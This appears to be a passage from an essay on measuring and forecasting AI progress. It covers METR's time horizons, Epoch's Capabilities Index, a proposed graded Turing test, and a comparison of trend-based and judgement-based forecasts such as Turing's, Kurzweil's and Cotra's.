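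The human times may also be wrong. If everyone METR hired took twice as long as a typical professional, every task time and every horizon would be twice what it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data under various assumptions about such errors. Individual horizons could change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10%.

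Errors that grow with the length of the task would be more serious. METR may have introduced one by giving the hardest tasks to its best people, who would finish them sooner than a typical professional. The times for long tasks would then be too short, so the horizons of the strongest models would be too low and growth would look slower than it is. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this error.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

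Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, uses the ideas of item response theory to combine many benchmarks into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, introduced the method, and Epoch applies it in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Each model *m* has a capability C, and each benchmark *b* has a difficulty D and a slope k. The model's expected score is

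1/(1 + e^(−k(C − D)))

Epoch AI fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, much as Celsius gave two fixed temperatures the values 0 and 100. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140, these two models should score 27% and 73% if the slope is 0.1, and 5% and 95% if it is 0.3. A steep benchmark separates models of similar ability well, but Epoch AI notes that models soon improve beyond the range it can measure. Flatter benchmarks are useful over a wider range of ability.

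In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on the index. Unlike a time horizon, an ECI score isn't in everyday units, so readers have to convert it into expected benchmark scores to understand what a model can do. But the index can use any benchmark with a percentage score, even if no one has timed people on its tasks.

Epoch AI calls this work "just an early attempt" and says that it needs better ways to make sure that different models' scores on a benchmark are comparable. Ho and colleagues suggest using the method to detect a sudden acceleration, for example if AI begins to speed up its own development. Their test assumes that an acceleration starts at a single point, but a real one might build up gradually.

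The choice of scale also matters most when measuring acceleration. Lewis compares the index to IQ, where the difference in ability between scores of 120 and 130 may not equal the difference between 100 and 110. If the formula holds, then on any given benchmark a gain of ten ECI points always multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor. But, as with Elo, a different scale could predict the same scores and show a different curve over time.

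The choice of benchmarks also affects how models rank, as it would with any set of tasks. For example, a model trained mainly for coding will rank higher if Epoch includes more coding benchmarks.

### Running out of long tasks

Both measures have many possible values, and they avoid the drift of human judges because most of their tasks don't change and a computer marks them. METR can also correct mistakes afterwards. In March 2026, METR (2026) reported a curve-fitting error that had tended to make weak models' horizons too short and strong models' too long, and it recalculated the horizons from the stored results. No one could recalculate a Turing test this way if its interrogators had been careless.

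A bigger problem is that the suite has too few hard tasks. To find the point where an agent's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks that the agent fails, and by early 2026 the best models were passing most of the suite. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours, which spans more than three and a half doublings. In May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

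Longer tasks take a lot of work to add. If four professionals each spend a month on the same task, they work about 670 hours to add one point to the curve. In January 2026, METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had timed people on only 5 of them (METR, 2026). Faisal reports that the human times in November's new suite are mostly estimates too. The top of METR's graph, which matters most for forecasts, therefore depends heavily on experts' guesses about how long tasks would take.

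The ECI is easier to extend to more capable models, because Epoch can add a hard benchmark without timing people on its tasks. Epoch needs only scores from some models on both the new benchmark and older ones. But the link between the benchmarks is weak if almost every model scores close to zero on the new one or close to 100% on the old ones.

### From test tasks to real work

Most of METR's tasks have clear instructions and a definite right answer, and don't require knowledge of a particular company. Many jobs include long stretches of work quite unlike any of METR's tasks. A two-hour task is one a new employee or freelancer could finish in two hours. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could do them at once.

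METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but the horizons were very different. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. The method hardly works in some fields. Nguyen and Fithian report that when METR tried it on questions about videos, how long a question took humans was a poor predictor of whether models got it right.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark-based horizons with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, Naam put the horizon for real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates that convert a model's ECI score into a METR-style horizon were 33 times longer for OpenAI (roughly nine hours) and 41 times longer for Google (roughly six hours).

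Gaps of that size are consistent with METR's warning about other kinds of work, and a constant gap would leave the doubling time unchanged. Naam's more important claim is that the gap has been growing since June 2026. If that continues, benchmark trends will increasingly overstate how fast AI is improving at real work. But a few months of data from two companies are weak evidence, especially since the companies may define a task differently from METR.

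A high ECI score doesn't guarantee success at work either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's office. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Like any single threshold, this standard doesn't show how close each model came or how quickly the gap is closing.

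### A Turing test with many thresholds

Testers could grade a Turing test by the length of the conversation, as METR grades its tasks by how long they take humans. In a three-party game, an interrogator who guesses at random is right 50% of the time, so 75% is a natural threshold, halfway between guessing and certainty. A machine's "conversation horizon" would be the game length at which interrogators correctly pick the human 75% of the time, and better machines would have longer horizons.

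Suppose a machine's horizon is eight minutes. A curve like METR's, adjusted so that it starts at 50% instead of zero, might then look like this:

| Length of game | Interrogators correct |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 56% |
| 4 minutes | 63% |
| 8 minutes | 75% |
| 16 minutes | 87% |
| 32 minutes | 94% |

An interrogator's skill can go on the same scale. An interrogator who does as well in four minutes as a typical person does in eight is one doubling better. Each result would then depend on three numbers: the machine's humanlikeness, the interrogator's skill and the length of the game. Item response theory could estimate the first two from the verdicts.

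Jones and Bergen's results allow rough estimates of such horizons. Their online participants were right about ELIZA in 73% of five-minute games and 83% of fifteen-minute games, which puts its horizon at about six minutes. Against students, who were right 82% of the time after five minutes, its horizon must be shorter than five minutes. For GPT-5 and LLaMa with the persona, we know only that the horizon against online participants is more than fifteen minutes, because those participants were right less than half the time.

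If interrogators score below 50% against a machine, the result doesn't fit the curve, so a tester would need to train them with feedback until they scored at least 50%.

For the data to support a trend, the tester would have to randomize the length of each game, because interrogators who choose when to stop may talk longest to the most convincing machines. Each interrogator should also face several machines, including old ones such as ELIZA for reference. Twenty verdicts would measure one interrogator's accuracy only to within about 20 percentage points, so it would be more practical to estimate the skill of whole groups, such as students, AI specialists or fraud investigators.

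Playing a hundred games at each of four lengths (2, 8, 32 and 128 minutes) would take 283 hours of interrogators' time for one machine and one group. Three groups would take 850 hours, and the human witnesses would have to spend another 850. Even then, the hundred games at the length nearest the horizon would, on their own, locate it only to within a factor of about 1.6 in either direction. That is accurate enough to show a horizon growing from ten minutes to two hours, but not from ten minutes to twelve minutes.

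Before paying for all this, a tester should check that longer games really are harder for machines. The evidence for this is weak so far. If most interrogators spend the extra hour on more small talk, their accuracy might level off at 65% and never reach 75%. The machine would then have no horizon, just like a machine that talked exactly as people do, even though a more inventive interrogator might catch it in ten minutes.

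## Extending the trend: forecasts and how they fared

Nobody has measured conversation horizons yet, so METR's time horizons are the best trend to practise on. If the horizon is now H hours and doubles every d months, then in t months it will be

H × 2^(t/d)

The hard parts are choosing d and judging how wrong the answer might be.

### From one hour to 27

Kinniment and colleagues put the best horizon at about one hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours in November 2026. Going from 1 to 27 takes about 4.75 doublings. They took 20 months, or 4.2 months each. METR's own estimate of the current doubling time is 3.6 months, and its estimate for 2019 to 2025 was seven. Starting from 27 hours, these rates give very different forecasts:

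| Doubling time | November 2027 | November 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (METR's latest) | 270 hours | 2,700 hours |
| 4.2 months (the two endpoints) | 200 hours | 1,400 hours |
| 7 months (METR's older trend) | 90 hours | 290 hours |

At either of the faster rates, AI agents a year from now would have a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person five to seven working weeks. The fastest and slowest forecasts differ by a factor of three after one year and a factor of nine after two.

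An error in the latest measurement distorts the forecast more when the trend has only two points, because it changes both the starting level and the slope. Suppose the true figure for November 2026 is 13.5 hours instead of 27. The doubling time is then 5.3 months, and the forecast for November 2027 falls from 200 hours to 64. If the true figure is 54 hours, the forecast rises to 590. A twofold error in the measurement becomes about a threefold error in the forecast a year later. Fitting a line through many models makes the forecast depend less on any one of them.

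METR also changed its tasks between the two dates. In January 2026 it revised the suite and described the trend as "somewhat sensitive to task composition", and in November it added harder tasks. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January revision, notes that METR estimated much faster recent progress after the change. Calculating a trend from single results on different suites can be badly misleading. The horizon doubled every two and a half months between GPT-5 (2 hours 17 minutes, August 2025) and Claude Opus 4.6 (12 hours, February 2026), but only every 7.7 months from then to November, when it reached 27 hours. Much of that apparent slowdown probably comes from noise and the change of tasks.

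The forecaster also has to choose a curve. METR found that an exponential fitted its 2019–2025 data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a fixed date. It rejected an S-shaped curve because it had seen no sign of growth slowing, but noted that the early part of such a curve looks exponential. A horizon with a ceiling of 1,000 hours could look almost the same today as one without. With an initial doubling time of 4.2 months, the capped horizon would reach about 170 hours in November 2027 instead of 200, and 590 a year later instead of 1,400.

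Some forecasters have reasons to expect the trend to slow. *METR Time Horizons* calculated early in 2026 that horizons were growing tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months. It expected slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizable share of companies' spending on computing. METR's November estimate of the doubling time is also 3.6 months, so the slowdown had not appeared by then.

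### A forecast revised after seven weeks

In January 2026, Cotra forecast the best horizon METR would have measured by the end of the year. The best so far was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours by December. She raised her median to 24 hours because recent progress looked faster, and gave 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles.

Then METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours. In March, Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it. She knew the new estimate was noisy, but she had other evidence, including agents that had written a C compiler, a task that would take a person weeks or months.

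The November figure of 27 hours is much closer to her January forecast than to her March one. The comparison isn't a fair test of the revision, because she was guessing about tasks like those in the old suite and METR had added harder ones. Still, it suggests caution about abandoning a long trend because of one point, especially one with such a wide margin of error.

### Turing's two dates

Turing had no trend to extend in 1950, because no machine could yet play his game. He forecast that by about 2000, average interrogators would mistake the machine for the human at least 30% of the time after five minutes of questioning. In 2014, the organisers of a University of Reading competition marking 60 years since his death claimed that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had reached this threshold by convincing 33% of the judges that it was human.

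If the 2014 result counts, Turing's forecast was 14 years too early. But Temtsin and colleagues point out that the judges may have been lenient because Goostman posed as a child. Someone who rejects that result could instead use October 2023, when interrogators in an online two-party test began judging GPT-4, with its best prompt, to be human about half the time. That would make the forecast 23 years too early.

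ELIZA, a program from 1966, makes the date harder to settle. In Jones and Bergen's recent five-minute games, it deceived online participants 27% of the time and students 18% of the time. Both rates fall short of Turing's 30%, so the date is still 2014 or 2023. But if the online participants had been slightly easier to fool, a program written 34 years before Turing's deadline would have met his mark, so the date depends heavily on who counts as an average interrogator.

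Turing also specified a computer with about 10⁹ bits of storage. In Rahimov and colleagues' five-minute games, the small model Llama 3.2 1B deceived 29% of interrogators when it had a persona. The model needs well over ten times as much storage as Turing specified, so his figure was a fairly good guess for 1950.

Turing's 1952 remark that an unrestricted test would take at least 100 years implies that no machine will pass one before 2052, so it is too early to score. GPT-5.2 did about as well as chance in the Finnish games, some of which lasted over an hour and a half, but the interrogators were not experts and compared only a handful of answers. If a machine passes a long, demanding test in the next 25 years, this forecast will have been too pessimistic, whereas his forecast for the easy version was too optimistic.

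### The bet on 2029

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer will pass a hard version of the Turing test by 2029. *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the rules they agreed, and the Long Now Foundation administers the bet. The stakes, $20,000 in total, will go to a charity of the winner's choice.

Three judges each interview four hidden candidates, three people and the computer, for two hours per candidate, or 24 hours in total. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates by how human they seem, and the computer must rank at least as high as two of the three people. The ranking matters because three judges are a small sample. A machine with a 30% chance of convincing each judge would convince two or more of them about 22% of the time.

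Kurzweil did not claim that Eugene Goostman had proved his forecast right. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he found the chatbot lacking, published a transcript of a conversation with it, and expected a long period of dubious claims that computers had passed the test. Disagreements since then over whether computers have passed suggest he was right to expect this.

In September 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning. Two months earlier, traders on Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* had given him 60%. Some of the difference may be because the Manifold question resolves in his favour only if the foundation announces that he has won, so traders had to consider whether anybody would organise the test in time.

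Metaculus also asks when an AI will first pass a "long, informed, adversarial" test, one that lasts for hours, with judges who understand AI's weaknesses and try hard to expose them. In September 2025 the median answer was April 2029, with a range from September 2026 to December 2033. The early end of that range has now passed. The tests published so far fall well short of this standard, since most lasted only minutes and did not use expert judges.

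Written terms matter because people are tempted to change a test when machines get better at it. The Loebner Prize originally offered $100,000 for passing a two-party text test. Temtsin and colleagues report that the organisers later required a "Total Turing Test", for which a machine needs a robot body, partly because chatbots were improving at the text test without showing any capacity to think. A 1991 forecast of when a program would win the money would then have depended on progress in robotics.

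### When would a computer beat the chess champion?

Chess allows a more direct comparison, because people forecast the same event with and without a trend. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world champion within ten years unless the rules barred it, but it took 39 years. The first complete chess program was only a year old when they made the prediction, so Simon and Newell had no series of ratings to extend. By AI Impacts' figures, programs would have had to gain about 2,000 rating points to get from about 800 to champion level in time. That is about 200 points a year, whereas programs later gained about 50 a year.

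Kurzweil, in *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), expected a computer to beat the world chess champion by about 1998. He had noticed that programs were gaining roughly 45 rating points a year while the best humans stayed at about the same level, so he extended the trend to the point where programs would catch up. Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the reigning champion, in 1997.

Kurzweil's forecast succeeded partly because of the event used to judge it. Deep Blue won one short match on specialised hardware, but the best program on the Swedish list did not pass Kasparov's record rating until 2006. Judged by that later event, the forecast was eight years too early.

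The same list shows how much a longer record helps. A straight line through the leaders of 1984 and 1990 reaches Kasparov's 2851 points in 1999, seven years too soon. A line through the leaders of 1984 and 1997 reaches it in 2005, only a year too soon. The forecast from 1997 had twice as many years of data behind it, but it also started much closer to its target.

### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

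Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored a range of recent predictions, including his own. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic.

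Many of these forecasts were about graded scores. In August 2025, Todd expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, but models had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

Todd did better on METR's scale. Most forecasters expected the 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Todd had predicted six hours. If the 80% horizon is still about a fifth of the 50% horizon, November's 50% horizon of 27 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of 5.4 hours, so his forecast looks good.

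Todd gives two reasons for his misses. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also didn't fully appreciate that a rise in a score from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

A forecast can be badly wrong if it extends accurate data on the wrong scale. Suppose a model starts at 2% and its odds of a correct answer double every six months. Its scores at six-month intervals are 2%, 4%, 8%, 14%, 25%, 40%, 57% and 72%. Someone who extended the first two in a straight line would predict about 15% for the eighth score instead of 72%.

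Forecasts of a single mathematical breakthrough did much worse. In December 2024, over 1,000 published AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. AI agents had found the solution and a computer had checked it. Todd had given this only a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027, because he thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

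Public predictions can also overestimate progress. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions by September, and four had failed. The failures included Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that radiologists would become obsolete by 2021 and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The fifth, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, came true in 2025. But the site collects the "loudest" predictions, which are not a fair sample of forecasts.

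### Did forecasters with a trend do better?

These are the clearest cases:

| Forecast | Main basis | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950: interrogators wrong 30% of the time | judgement | about 2000 | 2014 or 2023 |
| Simon and Newell, 1958: computer chess champion | judgement | by 1968 | 1997 |
| Kurzweil, 1990: computer beats chess champion | ratings | about 1998 | 1997 |
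| Felten, 2018: chess ratings stop rising | ratings and mistakes | about 2020 | nearly flat from 2020 on one list, still rising on others |
| Survey, 2024: AI solves a famous maths problem | judgement | about 2054 | 2026 |
| Todd, 2025: FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | two possible trends | 32% | 94% by September |
| Cotra, January 2026: time horizon at the end of 2026 | METR's trend | 24 hours | up to 27 hours in November |

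Three of the four forecasts that used a trend came fairly close, while all three based on judgement missed by more than a decade. But seven hand-picked cases can't establish a rule, and the comparison is biased towards the trend-based forecasts. Cotra forecast less than a year ahead, whereas Turing forecast fifty years ahead. Kurzweil predicted a similar event to Simon and Newell, about equally far ahead, but his task was easier because programs were already strong chess players by 1990.

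A graded score is also useful when the first forecast is wrong, because it can show the error early. By the end of 2025, Todd could see that FrontierMath scores were already above the level he had expected for the end of 2026. He corrected his method and reports that his later forecasts were more accurate. The researchers who expected a famous maths problem to remain unsolved until 2054 had no comparable score for tracking progress towards a solution. Other maths scores could have helped only if the researchers had known how those scores related to solving an open problem.

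### Which level counts as human?

Kurzweil could predict when a computer would beat the world chess champion because the champion and the programs were rated on the same scale. Turing's game also has a point that represents human level, a 50% win rate. METR's time-horizon scale has no such point, so anyone forecasting when AI will match human professionals must first decide what time horizon that corresponds to. METR warns that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could do every job with an eight-hour day.

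Here are the dates for three possible answers, starting from 27 hours in November 2026:

| Horizon required | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 4.2 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | September 2027 | October 2027 | June 2028 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | October 2028 | January 2029 | July 2030 |
| A 40-year career (80,000 hours) | May 2030 | December 2030 | August 2033 |

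The dates are close together because, at 4.2 months per doubling, the horizon grows from a month to a career, which is 480 times as long, in little more than three years. ErnestScribbler found that measurement errors could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but for the same reason this would move the dates by only five months. If exponential growth continues, a forecaster can be very unsure of the required horizon and still get the date roughly right.

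That reasoning fails if AI performance improves at a different rate on real work than on the tests. If time horizons double every 4.2 months, a fixed gap as large as the ones Naam found at OpenAI and Google would delay an event by about two years. But if real-work horizons took twice as long to double, the delay would grow every year, and forecasters could not detect this from the benchmark trend alone.

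Even the benchmark-based estimates of current time horizons differ. Naam reports one, inferred from models' scores on Epoch AI's index, that puts the best 80% horizon at 26.7 hours in September 2026. METR's estimate of 27 hours in November is for 50% success, which suggests an 80% horizon of five or six hours, about a fifth of the figure Naam reports.

Some abilities may not correspond to any level on the scale. Newsroom America explains that reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and maths, where a computer can check answers, but is harder to apply to work such as choosing a research direction, where success is vague or slow to confirm. A model could reach a 2,000-hour horizon on checkable tasks and still choose research directions badly.

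Cotra suggests that the important level might instead be lower than it looks. People usually divide a year-long software project into shorter pieces, so agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks might together manage projects of any length. She doubts this would fully work, because dividing a project well requires understanding the whole. But if it worked for many projects, a forecaster waiting for a 2,000-hour horizon would predict too late a date for the event.

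A forecast event can also change the trend before it happens. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved up their forecast for a "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human ones without AI. The most bullish forecaster had previously given even odds of this happening before 2029. All of them now think it will probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development.

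They changed their minds because METR had estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR would not have been surprised by any rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. Kurzweil never had to allow for this kind of feedback in chess, because chess programs gained 50 points a year without helping anyone write the next program.
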